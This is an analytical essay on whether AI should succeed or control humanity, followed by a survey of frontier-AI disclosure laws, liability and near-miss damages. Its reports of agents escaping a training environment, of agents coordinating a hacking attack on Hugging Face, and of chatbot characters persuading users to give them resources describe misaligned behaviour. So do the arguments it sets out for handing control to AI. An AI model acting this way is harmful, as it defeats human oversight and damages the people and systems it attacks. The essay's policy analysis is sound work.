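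The moral case depends mostly on the third premise, which Shiller defends by starting from the common belief that we shouldn't ruin the climate for a small gain of our own. Our choices about energy also affect who meets whom and which children are born, so the people who suffer in a hotter world would not otherwise have existed. If ruining the climate is still wrong, the reason must be that we chose a worse future over a better one, not that we made particular people worse off. Shiller argues that, for the same reason, we should improve the future when we can do so with little sacrifice.

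Shiller rules out force and suicide as ways of replacing humanity with AI. He imagines each human generation being smaller than the last, with the final humans enjoying the company of their artificial progeny. People would keep the right to have children. Shiller leaves open whether replacement is a duty and calls it only "the good and decent thing for us to do".

Shiller also answers several objections. If struggle and failure improve a life, designers could include them, for example by giving the creatures gambling problems. Repairing humans instead would probably be harder than building new minds, and repaired humans would still need farmland. If the world would be poorer without our species, a few small communities could preserve it. Shiller writes in a footnote that it is about as plausible that we should replace all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much. Some readers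 will take that as a reason to reject one of the argument's premises, and Shiller acknowledges that reading.

The ban on force is a bigger problem than Shiller acknowledges, because humanity probably would not die out by consent alone. Suppose 99% of people chose to have no children, and the remaining 1%, about 80 million people, had enough to grow by 1% a year. They would number 8 billion again in about 460 years. Humanity would die out voluntarily only if almost nobody refused. Otherwise, somebody would have to stop the remaining people from having children or take the land they needed.

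The harm to living people may not be small either. Many would count the end of all human families as an enormous loss, even if they were comfortable until they died. Shiller attributes this attachment to bias, but wanting grandchildren isn't a factual mistake that better evidence would correct. Anyone who holds that we should improve people's lives can't easily ignore what people most want from them.

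Some people imagine AI filling the galaxy, which raises the stakes but weakens the case for human extinction. Shiller's creatures need the space we occupy because they live on Earth. If AI systems could settle a galaxy of more than 100 billion stars, leaving the Sun to humans would mean giving up less than one part in 100 billion of those stars.

### Whether they would feel anything

Shiller assumes that artificial minds can be conscious and offers only a short argument for this in a footnote. The argument is that nerve cells appear to control what we do and engineers are getting better at imitating their functions, so a machine with enough artificial neurons should eventually act as we do. Shiller admits that such a machine might not feel as we do, and calls the view that we could never know "a very reasonable stance."

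If the creatures felt nothing, the 9 trillion units of well-being would be zero. Someone who simply multiplies could still favor replacement. At a 10% chance of consciousness, its expected value is 900 billion, against 500 billion for people. That person would be accepting a 90% chance of a world in which nobody feels anything. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might accept such a gamble and risk human extinction for a cosmos of blissful AI systems. (Utilitarians judge actions by the total well-being they produce.)

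Even a consistent utilitarian should want to wait. If the future could last a billion years, spending a thousand years studying consciousness would use up a millionth of it, so the study would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a fatal mistake by more than one in a million.

Asking AI systems whether they are conscious is little help for now. Kulveit notes that developers often instruct their models to deny being conscious, while in less supervised settings, the chatbot characters that people protect and that spread are those that claim to have feelings. In both cases, the answer has causes unrelated to whether it is true.

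### What a worthy successor would be worth

Daniel Faggella, a writer and podcast host, thinks that only a "worthy successor" should replace us, meaning an AI so capable and morally valuable that people should gladly let it determine the future. Faggella has described such an AI as standing "above man as man is above rodents" and measures its worth by "potentia". Shapiro, who once broadly shared Faggella's view, takes this word to mean something like "the spark of life" in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026).

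Rudolf Laine suspects that potentia escapes refutation by being vague. People who want a scientific measure of value often propose complexity, but on one standard definition, random noise is the most complex thing there is. If the measure is entropy, or disorder, the best universe is a thin cloud of gas, and if it is negative entropy, the best universe is frozen at absolute zero. Each measure correlates with things we like, but maximizing it would not produce them.

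Laine makes the same point with a forest. A stranger tells someone walking there that plastic plants and drones could be greener and have more birdsong. The walker lists other things that are good about real plants, such as their smell and the insects that live in them, and the stranger offers to build more of those too. The walker can't produce a complete list, and anything missing from it would be lost when the forest was replaced.

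Several readers thought this unfair. One pointed out that loggers have already cut down about 96% of the old-growth redwoods on the American West Coast, so the forests we have are hardly sacred. This reader described a better forest, with giant trees, glowing mushrooms and no mosquitoes. The reply shows that an improved forest needn't be a plastic one, and by analogy that some successor might be better than we are. But the imagined forest is better by human standards, for human visitors. Its trees grow handholds for climbers, and its bears never attack people. Its inventor also wouldn't want it to replace every forest on Earth.

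Another reader defended Faggella, taking potentia to mean a growing richness of life that respects individuals. On that reading, the important question is what kind of process should shape the future, and humans needn't disappear. This idea is more attractive, but it gives little support for replacing humans with AI.

### Letting AI decide

Control succession has a stronger case, because humans might survive it and even benefit. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) defends it at length. The pseudonymous blogger wrote it as a personal guest post for the research group Forethought while a visiting scholar there.

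Bentham's Bulldog expects AI systems to become more virtuous, more intelligent and much quicker than people. Nearly every past society did things we now consider atrocious, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first exception. Our mistakes could also become much larger, because most future minds may be digital and humans might ignore their suffering. Bentham's Bulldog therefore recommends giving most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on moral questions and change their minds.

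Bentham's Bulldog compares three futures. In the best, AI finds the correct moral theory and acts on it. In the second, no moral theory is correct, and AI works out a compromise among the views that people would hold after careful thought. In the third, nobody aims at any particular values. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the second future is worth less than 10% of the best, and the third less than 10% of the second. Human control would probably lead to the third future, which by these guesses is worth less than 1% of the best.

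These guesses make a mistaken handover look terrible too. The post gives the example of two respectable theories of population ethics. The goal in the first is to maximize total happiness, while in the second an extra life improves the world only if it is happy enough. The best world under the first theory could be worse than nothing under the second.

The post accepts that a handover should wait until AI systems are aligned, coherent, good at philosophy and tested on smaller decisions. It suggests surveying professional philosophers to check the systems' philosophy. But a system might impress every philosopher either because it had found the truth or only because it was very persuasive. Kulveit warns against confusing the two, and notes that some characters played by GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, had already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights.

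Bentham's Bulldog compares handing control to AI with electing representatives, and notes that we don't let children vote. Voters can dismiss their representatives and children can vote once they grow up, but people might never be able to take control back from a far more intelligent AI. The post requires systems that will revise their values, but people might not be able to make them do so.

It also proposes giving political rights to digital minds, who would eventually outnumber humans and make nearly all the decisions. If digital minds can suffer, this proposal is hard to dismiss. But whoever builds the most minds would then choose the electorate, and a government that feared losing an election could make copies of its digital supporters.

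A more modest plan would let AI advise and leave people to decide. Bentham's Bulldog expects people to ignore advice they dislike, just as they mostly ignore moral philosophers now. That is probably true, but it means the main benefit of a handover comes from overruling people. The post also proposes a compromise where humans keep the solar system and AI systems decide what happens in the rest of space. This would answer many people's objections if anyone could enforce it against the AI systems, which would be more powerful than humans.

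### Descendants and replacements

Nina Panickssery, who writes against successionism, accepts that it would be hard to justify a theory of value that required biological humans. She objects to replacement because she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her family to kinder and cleverer strangers. She doesn't mind chimpanzees evolving into humans, but she would object if chimpanzees raised llamas for meat and the llamas became intelligent and good, peacefully sterilized the chimpanzees and took over.

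To test whether this difference matters, suppose that two paths lead to the same wise and happy beings 10,000 years from now. On one path, people have children who differ slightly from them, and this continues for 400 generations. On the other, a company builds the beings next year, and people stop having children. Anyone who cares only about the result should prefer the second path, because the good lives begin sooner, but most people would probably prefer the first.

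Ancestry explains only part of that preference. If a government forced every generation on the first path to alter its children, the family line would survive, but the path would lose most of its appeal. If the new beings on the second path arrived over several centuries and grew up in families that wanted them, while anyone who preferred biological children could still have them, much of the objection would disappear, even though the new beings would have no human ancestors. Whether living people can refuse and whether a later generation can correct an earlier one's mistake seem to matter more than ancestry.

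Slow change can still lead to a result we wouldn't accept. If each generation kept 99% of what its parents valued, the 400th would keep less than 2% of what the first did. Everyone along the way might be content, though the first generation would have been appalled by the result. AI could also take over gradually, through many small decisions that each seemed sensible.

Some preference for descendants may remain after all this, and Panickssery would say it needs no further justification. One of her critics replied that people also have an inborn urge to hurt their enemies, which they rightly resist. But a wish for one's family to continue, unlike an urge to hurt people, doesn't usually give others a reason to object. The wish therefore seems a good enough reason to refuse replacement, though not to mistreat AI systems.

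### Alexander's conditions

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander explained what would make him more willing to accept AI successors. He would want them to be conscious, to be distinct individuals rather than something like a hive mind, and to care about art, science and philosophy for more than their practical uses. A machine that wanted only to make paperclips would still study physics, but it might have no music, which may exist only because of quirks in the human brain. Most of all, he would want them not to replace us by force.

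Alexander doesn't expect AI development to produce "by default" an AI that he would be comfortable ceding the future to. He does think that current models seem on track to be distinct individuals, and that with luck any AI smart enough to outcompete humans would be conscious. He doubts that people can avoid the choice by merging with AI. In chess, a human and a program together could beat a program alone for about ten years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, but now the human adds nothing.

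Alexander illustrates the condition about force with an alien fleet that is coming to kill us and take the Earth. The aliens are conscious and more advanced than we are, yet he bets that even Page would want humanity to win. He explains this by our rights to life, liberty and property, without claiming that humans are better. Bernard Williams's benevolent aliens are a harder test of Alexander's conditions. If they persuaded us to leave, or slowly bought everything we owned, they would replace us without force, and that might meet the conditions.

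He later went further on giving up control, saying in a 2026 essay quoted by Teslo that he would let a godlike AI choose its own direction "for itself and for humanity" once we had satisfied ourselves that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that we could ever establish that it was, and asks how most of humanity would have consented.

### Why the belief spreads, and how far it has spread

Kulveit asks why people adopt successionism, leaving aside whether it is true. Most people who build advanced AI know the basic arguments that it is dangerous, and almost everyone wants to see themselves as a hero. The belief that AI is humanity's rightful heir relieves that tension by letting builders see themselves as pioneers instead of as reckless. It also gains appeal by resembling admired causes, because its supporters can liken defending humans to defending racial privilege.

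This may be a fair description of some people in the industry, but it doesn't refute the desirability claim, just as it didn't refute Sutton's prediction. A commenter on the essay complained that it diagnosed its opponents before answering them, and that someone could write much the same thing about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit admitted that he had similar concerns about the spread of belief in AI doom. The essay's appendix does offer some direct counterarguments, including that successionists defend the mild claim that some form of succession might someday be good, then act as though this justified whatever form happens if nobody prevents it.

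There seems to be no survey of how many people think succession by AI would be good. In a May 2026 Vox article quoted by Torres, Sigal Samuel describes successionists as people who would hand the world to AI "even if that means we go extinct". Teslo thinks this position is uncommon, and Shapiro calls its supporters a "growing, but still small" chorus.

Striking quotations can make the view seem more common than it is. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) describes an interview in which the investor Peter Thiel was asked whether the human race should survive. His long hesitation attracted attention, but he answered yes. He then said that he wanted technology to transform people radically, which is different from wanting AI to replace them.

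Support for handing control to AI while humans survive appears to be more common. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community favors it, with more support inside the AI companies. But this was an informal guess, made three weeks after Teslo moved to San Francisco. The same post describes the idea as extremely unpopular with the general public.

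Several prominent people at the companies reject the idea. Mowshowitz reports that the safety researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak have done so, and that Amodei denied wanting to surrender human free will to AI. The post's author, Connor Williams, doesn't believe the denial, given Amodei's earlier writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz finds it consistent with Amodei's public record but thinks most AI companies have no better plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence.

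## What the succession claims imply for regulation

A prediction about the future doesn't tell a government what to do, and neither does a judgment about which future would be best. People still draw conclusions about regulation from both succession claims. Each conclusion needs a further premise, which its supporters often leave out:

| Belief about succession | Conclusion | Missing premise |
|---|---|---|
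| It is inevitable | Regulation is futile | Regulation has no purpose except to prevent succession |
| It would be good | Regulation is wrong | Any succession would be good, and rules would obstruct it more than improve it |
| It would be good only with a worthy successor | Regulation is necessary | Developers left alone would probably build an unworthy one, and regulators could improve the odds |
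| It would be bad | Governments must prevent it | Prevention can work and would not do greater harm |

### Inevitability and Sutton's fear of control

Regulation is not futile even if AI systems will eventually run the world. A law can still make it less likely that AI agents break into a health database next year, and it might also affect when succession comes and what the successors are like.

Anyone who is sure that succession is inevitable has little reason to fear that regulation will stop it. Yet the early texts of effective accelerationism oppose limits on AI while claiming that nobody can stop the acceleration. Supporters could reply that limits still cause delay, and that delay is harmful. But that argument is about the value of AI, and it would apply even if succession were avoidable.

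Sutton's opposition to regulation is mostly political and doesn't depend on the inevitability claim. In a 2025 speech reported by BetaKit, he complained of "calls to centralized control of AI", including letters asking for a pause, limits on computing power and efforts to align AI with people's goals. He compared them to controls on speech, tariffs and economic sanctions, and thought fear was behind them all. In a lecture in Singapore a few weeks later, described in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he warned that central authorities might become authoritarian or introduce "a sort of sclerotic friction in our lives". He prefers decentralized cooperation, in which people or machines with different goals work together for mutual benefit, though he admits that humans often "suck" at it.

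The fear of authoritarian control is reasonable, but it counts mainly against rules that give one authority power over everyone's AI. A duty to publish test results spreads information, and lawsuits leave decisions to many courts. Frontier development is also already fairly centralized. Sutton said in Singapore that people won't cooperate if they grow up where cooperation isn't rational, and that he wanted a world in which AI would find cooperation natural. Laws against theft and fraud are one of the main ways people have made cooperation rational.

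### Whether good successors justify haste

Sutton also told the Singapore audience that the outcome of AI development would be an "unalloyed good". Three months later, he told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly. If so, even someone who longed for a good succession might welcome a rule that prevented a bad one.

Accelerationists can answer that every year of delay does harm. Andreessen wrote in his 2023 manifesto that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths a form of murder.

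In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) calculated a much larger loss from delay. He assumed that our supercluster of galaxies has about 10^13 stars and that each could support 10 billion people, for a total of 10^23 people at a time. If each person lives for a century, every second of delay in settling those stars loses more than 10 trillion potential lives. If the people are computer simulations instead, the loss rises to about 10^29 lives a second.

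This looks like an overwhelming argument for speed, but Bostrom concludes that people who want to maximize total well-being should put safety first. Suppose a good future would last T years and be equally valuable in each of them. A delay of d years costs a fraction d/T of the total. If the delay lowers the chance of a worthless outcome by r, it gains roughly a fraction r of the total. The delay is therefore worthwhile if

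r > d/T

If the future lasts a billion years, a ten-year delay loses one part in 100 million of it. Lowering the risk by one percentage point gains one part in 100, a million times as much, and would justify a delay of 10 million years. A ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by just a millionth of a percentage point.

This calculation does not favor humans. Bostrom is concerned with the loss of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or of most of its potential, so a galaxy full of happy AI systems could count as a success. A successionist who counts total value should therefore accept a delay that reduces the chance that our successors feel nothing or use the galaxy's resources for something pointless.

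### Where the calculation breaks down

The result depends on giving full weight to people who might never exist. Bostrom also considers the view that our obligations are mainly to people who already exist. On that view, speed matters much more, because advanced technology might arrive in time to save them from dying of old age.

About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 60 million deaths that could have been prevented. In a world of 8 billion people, lowering the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, which justifies a delay of about 16 months. Andreessen's argument depends on an assumption like this one, which is very optimistic about AI. A more modest assumption would justify a longer delay. People who want AI to replace humans can't use his argument,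 because it works only if AI keeps humans alive.

Discounting, which counts benefits for less the later they come, also shortens the acceptable delay. At a rate of 1% a year, delaying the whole future by ten years lowers its value by about 9.5%, so reducing risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of only about a year. Bostrom notes that utilitarians commonly reject discounting for moral goods, and he thinks his conclusion could survive some discounting. But at a rate of only 0.1%, a ten-year delay that reduces risk by one percentage point roughly breaks even.

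Delay is also worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI, and it may not. Developers could spend ten years without making AI safer, or the careful ones could wait while the others caught up. Other dangers would continue in the meantime. If war or disease had a 0.1% chance each year of ending civilization, and advanced AI would have removed that danger, waiting ten years would add about one percentage point of risk, enough to cancel a one-point reduction in the risk from AI.

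A temporary halt might also become permanent. If nearly all the possible value of the future requires advanced AI, even a 1% chance of permanence would cancel a one-point gain in safety. Bostrom's reasoning therefore supports a delay that makes the eventual result safer, but gives a successionist no reason to accept a permanent ban.

### Choosing a worthy successor

Faggella's idea of a worthy successor seems to call for some regulation, because a company in a hurry might build an unworthy one. His interview series on governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, has included guests who want governments to intervene. Faggella's *Aza Raskin* presents the case for new global coordination, and Faggella's *Connor Leahy* presents the case for slamming the brakes on the AGI arms race. Hosting these guests doesn't commit Faggella to either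 policy, but someone who shared his goal could consistently support both.

It is harder to say what a regulator would do, because nobody has a reliable test for consciousness and "potentia" is too vague for a statute. If officials published a list of worthy qualities, companies would have a reason to train models to display them, and an official who disliked a company could find its model unworthy.

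A legislature could avoid most of this by regulating how succession happens instead of judging the successor. Alexander's most important condition was that AI should not replace us by force, and stopping people from taking others' lives and property by force is among the state's most basic duties. Lawmakers could also forbid steps people couldn't reverse, such as giving AI systems sole command of an army, until people understand the systems better.

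### Calls to keep people in control

If succession would be bad, there is strong reason to look for ways to prevent it. But the attempt might fail, or require a government so powerful that it became a danger itself. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) at least addresses how to prevent succession. It argues for closing the gates to AGI and superintelligence, and includes chapters on how not to build AGI and what to build instead.

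OpenAI's leaders partly agree with Aguirre but continue to build more capable models. Altman said in a November 18, 2026, interview that control could pass to AI by accident or design. According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), he and Greg Brockman agree that handing over control would be a "terrible idea" but differ on the risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which they published on November 30, presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

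They proposed that developers agree on limits that can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer show it has sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. In a short commentary with the same title, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

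That is a little unfair, since a limit that moves only after a developer has proved its safeguards could still stop an unsafe model. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Until those points are settled, each company can decide for itself that its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI said that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that this had "a real competitive cost". It wants shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind.

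The proposed metric is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Two models with the same perplexity could still differ considerably in how long they reason or how well they use tools. Perplexity thresholds would probably become outdated for the same reason that o1 made compute thresholds look outdated.

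Pope Leo XIV has rejected both succession claims more completely. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* reports that he addressed AI scientists on October 30, 2026, at a meeting organized by the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute. In the address, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*, Leo XIV (2026) said that AI's future is not predetermined and that people have a responsibility to guide, change and sometimes refuse its uses. He called machines tools, not persons, and quoted his encyclical's statement that they have no experiences and feel neither joy nor pain. He also warned that giving them rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave victims facing "a faceless entity".

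The warning about responsibility doesn't depend on his view of machine consciousness. Companies are legal persons, and people can collect damages from them because they own assets. If the law made an AI system responsible for its own acts and the system owned nothing, its victims couldn't collect damages from it, and the developer would keep its money. A legislature that believed AI systems could suffer might ban cruelty to them, as it does with animals, without shifting liability away from developers.

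The Pope also said that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must always stay under effective human oversight, and that AI should serve the common good instead of a privileged few. His last point, which he called perhaps the most urgent, was that people already know many of the ethical principles but need institutions, especially international ones, to apply them. He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, all of which OpenAI's proposal would also need.

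### Builders who welcome succession

A developer's belief in succession could weaken its reasons to be careful. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of ending with AI systems replacing humanity, and a precaution that would remove this danger would reduce the project's value by 5%. Most people would count replacement as a total loss, so they would expect to lose 10% without the precaution and would want it. A developer who thought a future of AI systems was worth 80% as much as a good human one would expect to lose only 2%, and would reject it. Liability wouldn't change that decision, because if humanity were replaced, nobody would be left to sue.

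But a law aimed at people who believe in AI succession would work badly. Executives would learn to keep quiet about their views, and a government that punished opinions about the distant future could punish other opinions too. The US military checks the reliability of people who handle nuclear weapons, and a law might require similar checks for the few employees who can copy or release a frontier model's weights. Those checks could reasonably cover a plan to release a model without permission, but not an employee's opinion of digital minds.

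Some developers might welcome succession, which is a reason to rely less on voluntary promises. Rules that bind every developer equally avoid this problem because they don't depend on what anyone believes. The reason is stronger if the belief is common among the people who make the decisions.

### Whether a state may favor humans

Liberal governments try not to impose one view of the good life on citizens who hold another. A successionist could object that a law to preserve humanity imposes such a view by turning a preference for our own species into public policy.

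The complaint is not a sound objection to laws that stop some people from ending everyone else's way of life. A state can protect its citizens' lives, homes and votes without deciding that humans are worth more than machines, just as it can stop a burglar without deciding who would make better use of the property. The US Constitution also lists securing liberty for "ourselves and our Posterity" among its purposes, so concern for later generations of humans is not new to government.

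The complaint has more force when people choose for themselves. If everyone freely decided not to have children, as in Shiller's gentlest version of replacement, a state that wanted humanity to continue would have to pressure them into parenthood. A state would also need a better reason than loyalty to the species to ban an adult from getting a brain implant.

Handing control to AI by majority vote is a harder case, because the people who voted against it would be bound by the result and later voters might be unable to undo it. Many constitutions require more than a bare majority for changes that are much easier to reverse.

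## Disclosure, liability and insurance

A legislature can act on nearer dangers without settling any question about succession. The mildest laws let a company decide whether to release a model, but change what it must disclose about its work or what it must pay if that work does harm.

### Three disclosure laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all make frontier developers disclose how they handle severe risks:

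| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute for coverage | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25 for the strictest duties |
| Revenue test for heavier duties | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year | None |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if higher |
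| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those that pass the revenue test. According to AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards they apply and how they protect unreleased model weights. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their own models internally.

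Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about their models and report serious incidents. But the law's penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a heavily funded startup with no revenue would face no fine for ignoring these duties.

The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. That list doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR, so the provision probably wouldn't protect an employee who took the same concerns to them.

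New York's law was originally stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

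New York kept some advantages. The bill text from the New York State Senate requires companies to describe their safety practices "in detail", and creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can add reporting duties without a new statute. Before developing or operating a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a statement with this office and help fund the office. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and the people to contact. This is a form of registration, and the office can't refuse a statement on the grounds that a model looks dangerous.

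Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Federal action could still overturn the state laws. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that in December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". But a president can't repeal a state law, so a court or Congress would have to agree to the challenges.

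The EU's law covers more companies and requires more of them. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, help businesses that build on the model understand it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, secure it against theft, report serious incidents, and assess and reduce the risks. The duty to reduce risks goes beyond disclosure, although the company still decides when to release the model. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

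A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how companies can meet these duties. It gives them two days to file a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and up to 15 days for other harms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The Commission gained the power to fine these companies only in August 2026, and its cases tend to be slow. Its first fine under another technology law, the Digital Services Act, came two years after it opened the case.

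### The first tests in California

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was an early test of California's SB 53, and the state learned about the attack from the company's public announcement. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 AI agents had found the message board where they coordinated, and 700 joined the attack. Yet an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

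SB 53 requires reports of four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require a death or injury after a theft of model weights or a loss of control. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The attack caused no such harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. LawAI thinks the attack might have met parts of that definition but doubts that it met all of them.

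A duty to report near misses is most useful before anyone has died, so these thresholds defeat much of its purpose. New York copied them, and its shorter deadline doesn't apply to incidents they exclude. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, thinks the governor was wrong to choose the narrower law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

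The Midas Project, the watchdog group, accuses OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in another way, at least three times. In May, OpenAI published a framework in which it promised to rate each new model's risk from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. It then released three models, including GPT-6 Astra, without publishing the ratings, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. It assessed the models under an older framework, but the Midas Project points out that that framework doesn't cover loss of control.

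If a court agreed with the Midas Project, OpenAI would pay at most $3 million for three violations, which it earns in about 40 minutes. Under the EU's formula, Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone would allow a maximum fine of about $1 billion.

California has since sued OpenAI, but the complaint's caption cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance instead of SB 53. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office, November 2026) alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and for weeks missed signs that its agents had escaped. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of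 stonewalling its investigations. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If the state wins, it will have shown that general laws already cover some of this conduct, as opponents of new AI laws have long argued.

### What disclosure can correct

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and others, 2026), a report from researchers convened by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules. It argues that acting too early could entrench bad policies, while acting too late could leave people exposed. It still recommends that the state collect more information on serious incidents, strengthen outside evaluation and prepare for AI systems that do the research used to build their successors.

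Disclosure works best when someone can act on the information. A bank can choose a safer model, an investor can ask about a missing test, and a developer can slow down after learning that its lead is larger than it thought. SB 53 also makes some voluntary commitments legally binding and bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith.

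But SB 53 doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. A company could publish an honest estimate that its next model had a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, then release the model and still comply with the law. It could also drop a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February, if it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. People outside the company, who would bear most of the harm, would learn about the danger but be unable to reduce it.

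Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise little. The Midas Project could make its accusation against OpenAI because OpenAI wrote down specific ratings. A company that had promised only to "consider relevant risks" would be much harder to catch breaking its word. New York's requirement for detail may help, depending on how strictly the state's new office interprets it.

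### Negligence and strict liability

Liability gives a developer a financial reason to reduce the danger as well as describe it. American law usually handles accidents under negligence, which requires victims to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their harm. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts apply strict liability to a few activities, such as blasting with explosives, that are dangerous even when done carefully.

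Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing a $1 billion accident, and $20 million of extra testing would lower this to 1%. The testing would prevent $40 million of expected harm, so a court would probably call a company negligent for skipping it. After the testing, the remaining 1% chance leaves $10 million in expected harm. The victims bear that loss under negligence, because the company was careful, while the company bears it under strict liability.

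The choice of liability rule can determine whether a company releases the model. A company that expects to earn only $6 million from the model after paying for the tests will release it under a negligence rule but not under strict liability.

Strict liability also spares courts from deciding what counts as reasonable care in a field where the best methods change every few months. Trout notes that negligence also requires too little of companies that could cheaply do more, because it sets a single standard for a whole industry. But developers don't collect all the benefits of their models. If a model helped scientists find a drug, patients would gain far more than the developer earned. Making developers pay for every harm when they receive few of the benefits could stop some releases that would have been good for society.

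### Charging for near misses

Neither rule deals with a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes letting courts award extra damages after a small accident if the same conduct could have caused an uninsurable catastrophe. Courts normally reserve such punitive damages for malicious or reckless behavior. Weil would drop that requirement, because the purpose is to make the company pay in advance for a disaster it could never pay for afterward.

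Let p be the chance that the conduct causes a disaster, H the size of the disaster, and q the chance that it causes a smaller accident that a court can compensate. The extra damages for each smaller accident should be

D = pH/q

Suppose the conduct has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. Its expected harm, pH, is $1 billion. If the conduct causes a compensable accident one time in ten, the company should pay $10 billion for each such accident on top of ordinary compensation. The company then expects to pay an extra $1 billion on average, which equals the expected harm.

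A precaution that halved the chance of disaster without changing the number of small accidents would lower the charge to $5 billion. The company's expected payment would fall by $500 million, so it would be willing to spend up to that much on the precaution.

The Hugging Face attack is close to the kind of accident Weil has in mind. Hugging Face's own losses might come to a few million dollars, and an ordinary lawsuit would cover only those losses. Under Weil's rule, a court would also ask how often testing skilled hacking agents without proper monitoring would end in a catastrophe.

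The court would need to estimate the chance of disaster, and people who have studied the question disagree widely about it. The charge would be $100 billion if the jury believed an expert who put the chance at 1 in 1,000, but $1 billion if it believed one who put it at 1 in 100,000. Courts estimate other uncertain quantities, such as the income that a dead child would have earned, but they rarely have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened.

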